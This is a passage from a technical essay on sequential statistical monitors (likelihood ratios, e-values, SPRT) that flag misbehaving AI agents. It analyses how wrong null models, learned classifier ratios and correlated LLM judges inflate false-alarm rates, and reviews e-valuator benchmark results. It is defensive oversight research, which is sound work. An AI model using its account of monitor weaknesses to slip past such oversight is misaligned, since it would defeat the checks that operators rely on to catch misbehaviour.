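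The theorem also applies to misbehaving agents. If such agents trigger flags on 4.5% of steps instead of 10%, the evidence against them drifts downwards and about half of them never trigger an alarm. In the long run, the monitor raises an alarm on every agent with a flag rate above 5.03%, but not on all of those below it, whether or not they are behaving acceptably.

### Short and long trajectories

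The long-run rates overstate the problem for an agent that takes only a few dozen steps. Exact binomial calculations for the one-sided flag monitor, with its threshold at 100, give these false-alarm rates:

| Steps watched | True flag rate 2% | True flag rate 4% | True flag rate 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.15% | 1.7% | 6% |
| 45 | 0.29% | 3.9% | 14% |
| 65 | 0.40% | 6.1% | 23% |
| 105 | 0.51% | 9.8% | 36% |
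| No limit | 0.59% | 25% | 100% |

At a true rate of 4%, a monitor that stops after 25 steps raises a false alarm 1.7% of the time, so an operator with short tasks might barely notice the error in the null. That false alarm rate is still 11 times what it would be if the null were correct.

False alarms take time because the monitor reaches its threshold only after a long run of bad luck. Tilting, a technique covered in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Random Walks and thresholds* (2011), describes these runs. It reweights every outcome by exp(hZ), which turns a flag rate of 4% into 4% × 5^0.27, or about 6.2%. Acceptable agents that trigger an alarm behave as if 6.2% were their true rate. The evidence against them builds slowly, so their false alarms come after about 260 steps on average. Even at a true rate of 6%, where a false alarm is certain, the average wait is about 310 steps.

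A maximum sample size has a similar effect in a test tabulated in the tutorial *Binomial SPRT*. The probability that the test crosses its boundary for a high event rate is 0.1% when the true rate is 2%, 1.9% when it is 4%, and 10.8% when it is 6%. The test uses between 35 and 54 observations on average at these rates.

An agent that works for days doesn't have this protection, and restarting the monitor for each task doesn't help. If the monitor treats 1,000 steps as 40 tasks of 25 steps and resets the evidence to 1 at the start of each task, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 49% when the true rate is 4%. That is roughly twice the limit for one continuous run. With a correct null, the probability would be about 6%.

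### Scores with a normal distribution

Many monitors use a continuous score instead of a flag. Suppose the operator scales a score, with higher values meaning worse behaviour, so that the null is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The alternative has mean d and the same variance. For a score x, the log-likelihood ratio is

Z = dx − d²/2.

If acceptable scores really have mean m and variance s², then Z is also normal, with mean dm − d²/2 and variance d²s². The expected value of exp(hZ) is therefore

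exp(h(dm − d²/2) + h²d²s²/2).

Setting the exponent to zero and dividing by h gives

h = (1 − 2m/d)/s².

If d = 0.5, m = 0.05 and s² = 1.2, the mean is off by a twentieth of a standard deviation and the standard deviation is about 10% too large. Then h is 0.8/1.2, or 2/3, and a nominal limit of 1% becomes about 4.6%. The error in the mean alone would raise the limit to 2.5%, and the error in the variance alone would raise it to 2.2%.

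The effect of an error in the mean depends on its size relative to d, so a monitor designed to detect subtle misbehaviour tolerates less error. With d = 0.2 and the same true scores, h falls to 0.42 and the limit rises to about 15%. With d = 0.1, the mean of Z is zero, so a false alarm is certain eventually. An error of 0.05 is hard to rule out, because an operator needs about 1,500 independent scores to estimate the mean of a distribution with variance 1 to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

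### Choosing a smaller α

Lowering α does little to correct an inflated error rate when h is small. Each tenfold cut in α divides the bound by 10^h, which is about 1.9 in the flag example with a true rate of 4%. Reducing α from 1% to 0.1% therefore lowers the bound only from 28% to 15%, and a further reduction to 0.01% lowers it to 8%.

To bring the bound back to 1%, the operator would have to set α to 0.01^(1/h), or about 0.000005%, which raises the alarm threshold from 100 to about 22 million. Since the logarithm of the evidence against a misbehaving agent grows by 0.084 per step, reaching that threshold takes about 200 steps instead of 55. The normal example needs a threshold of only 1,000, because 1/h is 1.5 there.

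If the drift is positive, h doesn't exist and no threshold can limit false alarms in an unlimited run. A higher threshold only delays them, so the operator has to change the ratio itself, for instance by using a different null or clipping the multipliers.

### Errors in the alternative

An incorrect alternative lowers the test's power but doesn't raise its false-alarm rate in this way, because under a correct null the expected multiplier is 1 for any alternative, whether or not it describes real misbehaviour. *Sequential Test for Practical Significance* (2025) illustrates this with a mixture SPRT, which averages the likelihood ratio over a range of alternatives. In simulations where this range was wrong, the test lost power, but its false-alarm rate stayed within the limit and appeared to fall as the error in the range grew.

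The loss of power can be severe. In *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026), a test compares a fair coin with one that lands heads 80% of the time, but the real coin's rate is 55%. The null is false, yet the logarithm of the evidence falls by about 0.154 per flip on average. Here h is 0.69, so with a threshold of 20 the test has at most a 13% chance of ever rejecting the null.

However, the alternative must not depend on the data it is about to score. The same paper simulated 10,000 sequences of up to 500 flips of a fair coin, with a nominal error limit of 5%. An ordinary likelihood ratio rejected the null in 4.2% of the sequences, while a ratio based on maximum likelihood, which chooses the alternative that best fits the observed flips, rejected it in 22.5%. The null was correct in both cases, but the fitted ratio was not a test supermartingale. *Wald-Kernel* (Teng and Ertin, 2015) learns a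 ratio from samples and addresses the same requirement by constraining the ratio's average under the null to be 1. This constraint is harder to guarantee outside the training data.

### Small mismatches in tests of fixed length

Monitors that wait until the end of a task are also sensitive to errors in the null. In a likelihood ratio test with a fixed number of steps n, the error probability falls roughly as exp(−nE), where E is the error exponent. *Error Exponents of Mismatched Likelihood Ratio Testing* (Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas, 2020) calculates the worst exponent over all true distributions within a Kullback–Leibler divergence r of the assumed one. For small r, this exponent is lower than that of a correctly specified test by a constant times the square root of r. The square root has infinite slope at zero, so even a tiny divergence lowers the exponent noticeably.

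For small errors in the flag rate, the loss in the exponent is roughly proportional to the error, because the divergence under the square root is roughly proportional to the error squared. The square root is therefore less alarming than it sounds. For example, a fixed-length flag test might raise an alarm if the final evidence is above 1, which happens when more than about 5.03% of steps have flags. If the null of 2% is correct, the test's false-alarm exponent is 0.0165. If the true rate is 2.2%, the divergence is only about 0.0001, but the exponent falls by 17%, to 0.0137. At 2.4%, the divergence is nearly four times as large, while the loss in the exponent is 32%, a little less than double.

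Small losses in the exponent matter when n is large. Over 300 steps, exp(−nE) rises from 0.7% with the correct null to 1.7% when the true rate is 2.2%. Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas (2021) also find that a mismatch in the distributions harms a fixed-length likelihood ratio test at least as much as an adversary who can alter the observed frequencies by the same small divergence.

### What retuned thresholds can restore

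The same paper has a more optimistic result for sequential tests. Its corollary on the SPRT states that, with suitably chosen thresholds, a mismatched test can achieve the same trade-off between error exponents and expected stopping times as a correct one. Intuitively, the mismatch changes only how fast the log evidence drifts, so moving the thresholds can compensate.

That is exactly right when the test's log-likelihood ratio is a constant multiple of the true one. Suppose the means in the normal example are correct but both distributions have variance 1.2 instead of 1. The true log-likelihood ratio is then Z/1.2 at every step, so h is 1/1.2. Raising the alarm threshold from 100 to 100^1.2, or about 251, produces the same decisions as the correct test.

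The flag monitor doesn't meet this condition. With true rates of 4% and 10%, the correct ratio multiplies the evidence by 2.5 for a flag and by about 0.94 otherwise. The monitor's multipliers are 5 and 0.918, and rescaling their logarithms by a common factor can't produce the correct ones. Retuning the monitor's threshold to 22 million restores the limit on false alarms, but the monitor then takes about 200 steps to detect a misbehaving agent, compared with about 137 for the correct ratio with a threshold of 100.

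The corollary rests on a theorem about the SPRT's error probabilities whose formula gives the wrong exponent for this example. Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas express the exponent as a ratio of divergences instead of the root h. For the flag monitor that ratio is 1.46, which would imply a false-alarm rate near 0.1%, but the true rate is about 25%. Their proof leads to a different ratio, 0.40 here, which is also too high. The proof replaces the ratio between the true and assumed log evidence with its long-run average, then multiplies it by a threshold that grows without limit. Small departures from the average therefore don't disappear, and they affect how often rare errors occur. Both ratios equal h when the two log-likelihood ratios are proportional. The result about reversed drift doesn't depend on this formula.

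Retuning also requires the knowledge that the operator lacked. Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas acknowledge that their thresholds depend on the true distributions under both hypotheses, which may be unavailable. A one-sided monitor that only needs to limit false alarms requires just the true distribution of acceptable behaviour, because that distribution determines h.

An operator can also choose a threshold from samples without calculating h. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses independent samples from the null to find sharper thresholds for e-processes, including one that detects watermarks in language model text. The method aims to make tests that are already valid less conservative. To correct for a wrong null, the samples would have to be recordings that represent acceptable behaviour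 in deployment.

Even good recordings may leave h very uncertain. Suppose an operator has 1,250 independent steps from acceptable agents, and 50 are flagged. The estimated flag rate is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 5.2%. If the true rate is at the lower end, a threshold of about 2,500 would keep the false-alarm probability under 1%, but at the upper end the drift is positive and no threshold would keep it that low.

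## Likelihood ratios built from classifiers and judge scores

The flag monitor has a formula for its likelihood ratio, even if the 2% and 10% in it are wrong. A monitor that uses verifier scores doesn't have one, because nobody can write down how often an acceptable run produces the scores 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4. Operators usually have a few hundred recorded runs, each labelled a success or a failure. They train a classifier on these runs and convert its output into a likelihood ratio.

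### From a probability to a ratio

The conversion uses Bayes' rule. If s stands for all the scores so far, then

P(failure | s) / P(success | s) = [P(failure) / P(success)] × [P(s | failure) / P(s | success)].

To obtain the last factor, the likelihood ratio, the operator trains a classifier to predict from s whether the run will fail, converts the predicted probability to odds, and divides by the odds of failure among the recorded runs. Sadhuka and colleagues build e-valuator's statistic this way, with a separate logistic regression for each step that takes every score up to that step as input.

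Suppose 60% of the recorded runs succeeded. The odds of failure before any scores are then 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. After three scores, the classifier's estimate of the probability of success is 20%, so the odds of failure are 0.8/0.2, or 4. Dividing 4 by 2/3 gives a likelihood ratio of 6, so failed runs produce these scores six times as often as successful runs.

The divisor must be the class ratio in the classifier's training data. If the operator trains the classifier on equal numbers of successes and failures, its odds already equal the likelihood ratio, and dividing them by 2/3 makes the evidence 1.5 times too large. E-valuator estimates the evidence for the whole run so far with a single ratio, so this mistake would inflate the evidence only once and weaken a 1% limit to 1.5%. In a monitor that classifies each step separately and multiplies the results, the error compounds, and after ten steps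 the evidence is 58 times too large.

Sadhuka and colleagues train the classifier for step t only on runs that lasted at least t steps, but they divide by the odds of failure among all runs. The ratio therefore also includes evidence from the length of a run. If 40% of failed runs reach step 10 and only 20% of successful ones do, reaching step 10 doubles the ratio, whatever the scores are. This is legitimate as long as the link between length and failure holds in deployment. A batch of harder tasks could make successful runs longer, and their length would then raise the ratio even if none of their scores were bad.

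### Why a calibrated score does not limit false alarms

The base rate is also the reason that a well-calibrated verifier can't replace the ratio. A score is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the runs that score 0.3 succeed. Raising an alarm whenever a calibrated probability of success falls to α or below doesn't guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most α. The false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs that get a low score, whereas calibration concerns the share of successes among runs with a given score.

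Sadhuka and colleagues give an example in which 99% of runs score 0.005 and the other 1% score 0.5. The score is calibrated, so successful runs in the first group make up 0.495% of all runs, and those in the second make up 0.5%. With α at 1%, the rule flags every run in the first group and therefore about half of all successful runs, 50 times the intended limit. The likelihood ratio avoids this error. A score of 0.005 implies odds of failure of 199 to 1, but the odds were already 99.5 to 1 without the score, so the ratio is only 2.

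When successes are common, the same rule is too conservative. If 90% of runs succeed, a single look with α = 1% can flag at most about 0.1% of successful runs, well below the 1% allowed.

Checking a score repeatedly can also cause false alarms to accumulate, even if the score is calibrated at each step. Suppose half of all runs fail, and the score estimates the probability that a run will succeed. At every step, the score is 0.1 for all failing runs and one in nine successful runs, and 1 for the rest. Exactly 10% of the runs that score 0.1 succeed, so the score is perfectly calibrated at each step. But if a score of 0.1 triggers an alarm and a different ninth of the successful runs scores 0.1 each time, every successful run has triggered an alarm by step nine.

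### Accurate classifiers with inaccurate ratios

Using the ratio instead of the probability solves the base-rate problem only if the ratio is correct. The threshold 1/α needs no further adjustment if, at every stopping time, the evidence has an expected value of at most 1 whenever the agent is acceptable. Training a classifier for accuracy doesn't enforce this condition.

For example, suppose a verifier gives a warning on 1% of acceptable runs and 90% of misbehaving ones. The correct ratio is 90 after a warning and about 0.10 without one. With equal numbers of both kinds of run, the correct probability of misbehaviour after a warning is 90/91, or 98.9%. A classifier that outputs 99.5% makes the same decisions, so its accuracy is still 94.5%. But its odds are 199 instead of 90, and the expected ratio for an acceptable run is

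0.01 × 199 + 0.99 × 0.101 = 2.09.

An error of 0.6 percentage points in one probability doubled the expected evidence. Odds are most sensitive to such errors when the probability is close to 0 or 1, and a monitor with a threshold of 100 depends on those cases.

Some errors in a learned likelihood ratio don't affect the guarantee. Ramdas and Wang note that for a simple null, every e-value is either a likelihood ratio or never larger than some likelihood ratio. A learned ratio with an expected value of exactly 1 under the null is therefore the correct ratio against some alternative, and if that alternative is wrong, the error reduces only power.

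Small excesses compound when a monitor multiplies ratios step by step. If each multiplier averages 1.05 given the past, the expected evidence after 50 steps is 1.05^50, or about 11.5. Markov's inequality, which *Choosing alpha post hoc* (2024) applies to e-values, limits the probability that the evidence e is at least 1/α at a fixed step:

P(e ≥ 1/α) ≤ α × E[e].

With α at 1%, the limit at step 50 is therefore 11.5%, or 11.5 times α. In *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models*, Reyero-Lobo, Meziu and colleagues (2026) prove that the same limit applies to the probability of reaching 1/α at any step up to that point. If the multiplier at each step t averages at most 1 + ε_t given the past, the probability of reaching 1/α by step N is at most α times the product of the factors 1 + ε_t from step 1 to step N.

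The true false-alarm rate can be much lower than this bound. When acceptable agents trigger flags on about 3.2% of steps, the flag monitor's multiplier averages 1.05, and the monitor's false-alarm rate after 50 steps is about 1.9%. The bound is exact if the evidence at step 50 is always either 0 or 100, because an expected value of 11.5 then means that it is 100 with probability 11.5%. An operator who knows only the average excess can't tell how close the true rate is to the bound.

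Reyero-Lobo and colleagues study a test of whether one variable helps to predict an outcome once the others are known. The test keeps learning as data arrive, so its excess shrinks. The excess at each step is at most a constant times the product of two errors, one in the estimated distribution of the variable and one in the predictive model. In a linear example with normal data, the excess falls as 1/n². If an excess of 5% at the first step shrank at that rate, a 1% limit would never rise above about 1.09%. The excess does not shrink this way in a monitor that uses a fixed classifier, and if it stays at 5%, the limit passes 100% after 95 steps.

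E-valuator doesn't multiply separate ratios, so its errors don't compound in this way. But it trains a separate classifier for each step, so its ratios may not form a test martingale, even if each one averages exactly 1 on acceptable runs. Without a test martingale, Ville's inequality doesn't apply, and adding up the Markov bounds for the individual steps limits the probability of a false alarm in a ten-step run to 10% instead of 1%.

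### When the two kinds of run are easy to separate

Beyond a certain point, a better verifier makes the likelihood ratio harder to estimate. When two distributions are very different, a classifier can separate them almost perfectly while its estimate of the ratio is badly wrong. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this the density-chasm problem. They tested a classifier on two normal distributions centred on zero, one with standard deviation 1 and the other a million times narrower. The classifier had the correct form and only one unknown parameter, yet its estimate of that parameter was still far from the right value with 10,000 samples. In the range they tested, the error fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially.

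They found that the problem appears when the Kullback–Leibler divergence exceeds about 20. In the flag example, a misbehaving agent adds 0.084 to the divergence per step, so a run would need about 240 steps to reach 20. With a verifier that adds 2 per step, it would need ten.

Rhodes and colleagues' solution is to create a chain of intermediate datasets between the two originals, estimate the ratio between each pair of neighbours, and multiply the results. Each classifier in the chain trains on two neighbouring datasets, but the final estimate applies all of them to data from the original distributions. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) reports that this mismatch can significantly degrade the estimate, although Rhodes and colleagues, who had also noticed it, found no harm from it in their experiments. Neither method guarantees that the ratio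 averages at most 1 under the null.

### Forcing the average to 1

A more direct approach is to build the condition into training, as Teng and Ertin did in 2015 with Wald-Kernel. It searches a flexible family of functions for a ratio that makes the sequential test short on average. The ratio must average 1 over the training sample from the null, and its reciprocal must average 1 over the training sample from the alternative.

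But the constraints hold only for the training sample. Suppose acceptable agents trigger flags on 3% of steps, and the training sample contains 500 such steps. The expected number of flags is 15, but more than one sample in ten has 10 or fewer. If the sample has 10, multipliers of 5 for flagged steps and 0.918 for unflagged steps average 1 on it and satisfy the first constraint, but they average 1.04 on new data.

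Teng and Ertin's formula for the false-alarm rate of a learned ratio uses the same root h that describes a wrong null. They prove that h tends to 1 as the training samples grow, if the observations are independent and the family of functions contains the true ratio. They give no bound for a training sample of a given size.

Their experiments also show how much the scale of a learned ratio can vary between methods. They compared Wald-Kernel with three other methods on the task of distinguishing two military vehicles in radar images. The log-ratios covered such different ranges that they rescaled those of the other three methods by hand, by factors of 0.2, 0.45 and 2.35, to make the curves comparable on one plot. As they note, rescaling doesn't change the trade-off between errors and test length, but it does change the error rate at a given threshold. If a method's log-ratios are five times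 too large, h is 1/5, and a threshold of 100 only guarantees a false alarm rate of at most 40%.

Including the new run in the normalisation can give an e-value an average of 1 by construction. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes the soft-rank e-value, which here would compare a new run with held-out acceptable runs. The operator computes a nonnegative number for each run, such as its estimated ratio, and divides the new run's number by the average over all n runs, including the new one. If the new run is acceptable and exchangeable with the others, meaning that their order carries no information, the result averages exactly 1, however bad the classifier is. The e-value cannot exceed n, so reaching 100 requires at least 99 held-out runs, and in practice more.

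Reyero-Lobo and colleagues use symmetry instead. They compare a model's prediction error on the real data with its error after they replace the variable being tested with a random substitute. If the variable is irrelevant, the difference averages zero, so 1 plus a small multiple of the difference averages 1. This discards information, and in theory the likelihood ratio should accumulate evidence faster. Yet on data about drug resistance in HIV, most of these symmetric e-values detected a mutation with a small effect, while the one modelled on the likelihood ratio did not. Reyero-Lobo and colleagues attribute this to errors in approximating the ratio. A learned ratio can therefore lose its speed advantage as well as its guarantee.

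### Counting the same evidence twice

Even if the ratio for each step is correct, the total is wrong when steps repeat the same information. Suppose a software fault makes the flag monitor count every step twice, whether or not it is flagged. Each step's multiplier is then squared. The equation that defines h becomes E[exp(2hZ)] = 1, where Z is the original log multiplier, and its solution is h = 1/2 instead of 1. An intended limit of 1% becomes 0.01^(1/2), or 10%. If every step is counted k times, h is 1/k and a limit of α becomes α^(1/k). For α = 1%, this is 22% when k is three and 40% when k is five.

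In the flag example, double counting has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 100 to 10. Two flags within the first 12 steps are then enough for an alarm. The false-alarm rate over 25 steps rises from 0.15% to about 3%, and the long-run rate from 0.59% to about 6%.

Verifier scores are prone to this error because a verifier usually rereads the whole run so far at each step. In Sadhuka and colleagues' experiments with tool-calling agents, the verifier receives the problem and the list of all tool calls so far. Suppose an agent makes an odd but harmless call at step 3 of a ten-step run. That call is in the verifier's input at step 3 and at each of the seven later steps, so it may lower all eight scores. If each low score alone multiplies the evidence by 1.8, a monitor that treats the scores as independent multiplies it by 1.8^8, or about 110, and raises an alarm because of one odd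 call.

Partial repetition has a smaller effect. Let ρ be the correlation between neighbouring scores. If the log-ratios are normal, each is correct on its own, and the correlation between scores shrinks by a constant factor with each step between them, then h is about (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). At ρ = 0.5, h is 1/3 and a 1% limit becomes roughly 22%. At ρ = 0.8, h is 1/9 and the limit becomes about 60%.

Most measurements of language-model judges cover several judges on one item rather than one judge at successive steps. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas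 independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, instead of the 99.99% expected if the judges' errors were independent. Those are odds of about 10 to 1 and 10,000 to 1, so treating the judges as independent would overstate the evidence a thousandfold.

If the judges' log-ratios were normal with the same correlation, multiplying all nine would give an h of about 0.24 and raise a 1% limit to 33%. Repetition may be worst when judges are confident, which is also when a score changes the evidence most. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models judged cases that another judge had got confidently wrong. They repeated its wrong answer in 32 of 36 verdicts, against 10 expected under independence. Across all 92 of that judge's errors on the same benchmark, they repeated 56%, against an expected 28%.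 A single model that rereads its own earlier evidence probably repeats itself at least as much.

One way to avoid double counting while keeping all the scores is to give each classifier the entire sequence of scores, as E-valuator does. The classifier can then learn that a second low score adds little to the first. However, the number of inputs grows with each step, and fewer recorded runs are long enough to train on.

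*Sequential Density Ratio Estimation for Simultaneous Optimization of Speed and Accuracy* (Ebihara, Miyagawa and colleagues, 2020) uses short overlapping windows instead. With windows of two observations, the method adds the log-odds from observations 1 and 2 to the log-odds from observations 2 and 3, then subtracts the log-odds from observation 2 alone because it was counted twice. If each new score is an exact copy of the last, a pair contains no more information than a single score, so the total doesn't change as copies are added. The formula is exact if each observation depends only on the one before it, or on the last N for longer windows. Ebihara and colleagues tested it on video. A verifier that rereads everything could react at step 20 to something it first read at step 2, and a short window would miss that dependence.

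### How e-valuator compares with simpler monitors

Sadhuka and colleagues tested e-valuator on six datasets with three agents: Aviary and OctoTools, which call tools, and Claude Sonnet 4, which reasons step by step. The verifier for the tool-calling agents was Claude Haiku 3.5, which output a probability of success after each call. The verifier for Claude Sonnet 4 was a process reward model, which is trained to score individual reasoning steps.

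| Dataset | Subject | Agent | Verifier's AUC | Verifier's calibration error | Did the ratio with a theoretical threshold stay within its limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical questions | OctoTools | 0.70 | 0.02 | Yes |
| MATH | Mathematics | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.69 | 0.18 | No |
| HotpotQA | General questions | Aviary | 0.65 | 0.14 | No |
| AIME | Mathematics | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.08 | No |
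| GSM8k | Mathematics | Aviary | 0.60 | 0.05 | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | General questions | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.09 | No |

The AUC is the probability that a random successful run scores higher than a random failed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. These verifiers are weak, so they are far from the density-chasm problem. The calibration error is the average gap between stated and actual success rates.

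Each experiment used 20% of the dataset for calibration and the rest for testing, and Sadhuka and colleagues averaged the results over 50 random splits. Half of the calibration data trained the ratio. The other half supplied successful runs from which e-valuator chose its alarm threshold. They compared it with four other monitors:

- The raw verifier raises an alarm when the score falls below α.
- The calibrated verifier does the same after recalibrating the scores on the recorded runs.
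- The thresholded verifier uses the raw score, with a threshold chosen from successful runs by e-valuator's procedure.
- Randomized Ville uses the same estimated ratio as e-valuator but takes its threshold from theory. The threshold is 1/α until the last step, where the monitor multiplies it by a random number between 0 and 1.

The random last step is valid for an exact likelihood ratio, but it uses up slack that would otherwise absorb some errors in an estimated ratio.

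On HotpotQA, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 0.4, Sadhuka and colleagues report these results:

| Monitor | False-alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Randomized Ville | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| E-valuator | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Thresholded verifier | 0.12 | 0.36 |

The raw verifier's false-alarm rate exceeded the limit by 20 percentage points, which is half the limit itself. Randomized Ville exceeded the limit by only one percentage point, but it also exceeded its limit on three other datasets. Sadhuka and colleagues think errors in the estimated ratio probably caused this. Randomized Ville stayed within the limit on the two datasets where the verifier had the smallest calibration errors. Six datasets are too few to establish a connection, especially since the classifier should correct for a miscalibrated score. The calibrated verifier also failed to keep its false-alarm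 rate below the limit.

E-valuator stayed within its false-alarm limit on every dataset and at every level tested, and it had the highest or equal highest power among the monitors that did so. Its power is hard to compare directly with the thresholded verifier's, because that monitor's false-alarm rate was much further below the limit. An operator who ran e-valuator on only a random 39% of tasks would have a false-alarm rate of 0.12 and a power of 0.30, which is lower than the thresholded verifier's 0.36. The HotpotQA figures therefore don't establish that e-valuator's statistic is better at low false-alarm rates. The thresholded verifier may have stayed so far below the limit because language models asked for a probability tend to give a few round numbers, so a threshold on the raw score can't be set finely.

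E-valuator also raised its alarms earlier. On HotpotQA at the same limit, it stopped failed runs after 3.2 steps on average, compared with 4.3 for the thresholded verifier. On MATH with a limit of 0.3, it needed 5.5 steps, compared with at least 6.8 for every other monitor. Stopping runs early on MATH preserved 86% of the agent's original accuracy with 84% of the tokens. Many of these alarms came after the first action. Sadhuka and colleagues infer that the first action matters greatly for success, but the first score may also reflect how hard the problem is.

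On MATH, a support vector machine gave almost the same results as logistic regression. With only 100 labelled runs, the estimated ratios were noisier, and the false-alarm rate and power varied more from split to split.

Schirmer and colleagues tested the theoretical threshold, 1/α, without the random last step, using e-valuator's estimated ratio to monitor two models on mathematics problems. With Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, the monitor stayed within its limits. With Mistral-7B, which solved 26%, it exceeded the limits of 0.05 and 0.1 but not the looser ones they tried. They reported no breaches for any other monitor, including the version that takes its threshold from recorded runs. Mistral-7B's low success rate may have contributed, since it leaves fewer successful runs for learning the null.

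An h below 1 would produce breaches at the strictest limits. If h is 0.8, a limit of 0.5 rises only to 0.57, but a limit of 0.05 rises to 0.09 and a limit of 0.01 rises to 0.025. A learned ratio that passes its tests at 0.3 or 0.4 may therefore still fail at the 1% limit an operator wants.

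## Tests valid for every distribution in a composite null

Even a perfect classifier describes only the pool of acceptable runs it learned from. A test of a composite null has to do more, because its false-alarm rate must be at most α for every distribution in the set, including the worst one:

max over P in the null of P(the monitor ever raises an alarm) ≤ α.

### Average and worst-case error

For a composite null, Wald suggested averaging the members' likelihoods with prior weights and using the average as the denominator of the likelihood ratio. Fellows (2018), in *Analysis of Large Scale Web Experiments Using Sequences of Estimators*, points out that a threshold of 1/α then limits only the average false-alarm rate over the prior. The averaged likelihood belongs to a single distribution, in which one member of the null is drawn from the prior and generates the whole run. Ville's inequality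 limits the false-alarm rate under that distribution to α, and this rate is the weighted average of the members' rates.

Suppose that 99.5% of acceptable agents trigger flags on 2% of steps. The other 0.5% rely on a faulty tool and trigger flags on 10% of steps, the same rate as misbehaving agents. If E is the flag monitor's usual evidence, the averaged ratio is

1 / (0.995/E + 0.005),

which reaches 100 when E reaches 199. An ordinary agent has at most a 1 in 199 chance of ever getting there, but every agent with the faulty tool gets there eventually. The average false-alarm rate is at most 0.995/199 + 0.005, or 1%, so the test meets its target with a false-alarm rate of 100% for one member of the null.

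In general, a member with weight w can have a false-alarm rate as high as α/w. The average rate is guaranteed to stay within α only if the weights match the mix of agents the monitor watches. If the faulty tool spreads to 5% of acceptable agents, the overall rate rises to at least 5%. Limiting false alarms to 1% for these agents too would mean missing at least 99% of misbehaving agents, because their flags look exactly the same.

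*Sequential Test for Practical Significance* also averages over the null. Its null hypothesis is that the data are normal with known variance and a mean between −δ and δ, a range of negligible effects. The test statistic is a ratio whose numerator averages the likelihood over a normal prior and whose denominator averages it over the same prior restricted to the interval. The paper argues that this ratio is a test supermartingale for every mean in the interval, using a simulation for the first observation and an intuitive argument for later ones.

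A short calculation contradicts this. The expected ratio after one observation averages exactly 1 over the restricted prior. Since it varies with the mean, it must exceed 1 for some means in the interval.

The false-alarm rate also exceeds its limit when the true mean is near the edges of the interval. The ratio equals the prior probability of the interval divided by its posterior probability. If the true mean is exactly δ, random fluctuations eventually push that posterior probability below any positive level, so an alarm is certain. The false-alarm rate of an unlimited run therefore approaches 100% as the true mean approaches δ from inside the interval. The rate stayed within its limit in the paper's simulations, but these covered only means up to 0.8δ and runs of at most 10,000 observations.

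### One-sided nulls

For some nulls, protecting every member costs nothing. If acceptable agents trigger flags at a rate p, the flag monitor's expected multiplier is

5p + 0.918(1 − p) = 0.918 + 4.08p.

This rises with p and reaches 1 at p = 2%. The test of 2% against 10% is therefore valid for every flag rate up to 2%, with the same threshold and power. The rate can change from step to step and depend on earlier steps, as long as it never exceeds 2% given the past.

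The general condition is a monotone likelihood ratio, which means that for any two parameter values, the density for the larger value divided by the density for the smaller one never decreases as the observation increases. Fischer and Ramdas cite a result of Robbins and Siegmund that, under this condition, a test built for the boundary value θ₀ is valid for every θ up to θ₀. This is because a lower θ makes small observations more likely, and those have small multipliers. The result still holds if the monitor estimates the alternative from earlier steps, and Fischer and Ramdas prove that it also holds with their correction for overshoot.

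Flag rates satisfy the condition, and so do normal scores with a known variance. If the variance is also uncertain, the operator has to find the worst combination of mean and variance. For a null with means up to 0 and variances up to 1.2, the worst combination is a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.2. Using a variance of 1.2 in both the numerator and denominator of the ratio makes the test valid for the whole null. If misbehaving agents' scores have variance 1, this lowers the growth rate by about 17%.

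### Universal inference

Many nulls have no single worst member. The customer-support agent from the earlier example runs code on 2% of steps in routine work and on 50% when a user asks for a chart, while a misbehaving agent runs code on 10%. A null that contains only the rates 2% and 50% prevents the false alarms on charts and excludes the misbehaving agent, provided an acceptable agent stays in one mode for the whole run.

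Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan proposed a general test for such nulls in 2020 and called it universal inference. After n steps, the evidence is

W_n = (probability of the data under the alternative) / (largest probability of the data under any member of the null).

This is valid because the denominator is at least the probability of the data under any distribution P in the null, so W_n is at most the ordinary likelihood ratio against P. If P is the true distribution, that ratio is a test martingale, so it reaches 1/α with probability at most α, and the same bound holds for W_n. W_n is therefore an e-process, though generally not a test supermartingale.

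With two members in the null, W_n is the smaller of two ordinary likelihood ratios. The first, against the 2% rate, is the flag monitor's usual evidence. In the second, against the 50% rate, a code step multiplies the evidence by 0.2 and any other step by 1.8. When the agent drawing a chart runs code on three of its first five steps, the first ratio is about 105, which triggered the original alarm. The second is 0.2^3 × 1.8^2, or about 0.026, so universal inference raises no alarm. Over 25 steps, the probabilities of an alarm are:

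| Agent | Null of 2% only | Null of 2% or 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Routine work, code on 2% of steps | 0.15% | 0.14% |
| Charts, code on 50% of steps | 99.99% | 0.12% |
| Misbehaving, code on 10% of steps | 24% | 16% |

Universal inference detects fewer misbehaving agents at first because ruling out a chart takes time. By step 45, the two monitors have detected almost the same share.

For the one-sided null of all flag rates up to 2%, universal inference raises the same alarms as the flag monitor. Whenever the flag monitor's evidence reaches 100, the observed flag rate is above 2%, so the best-fitting rate in the null is 2%.

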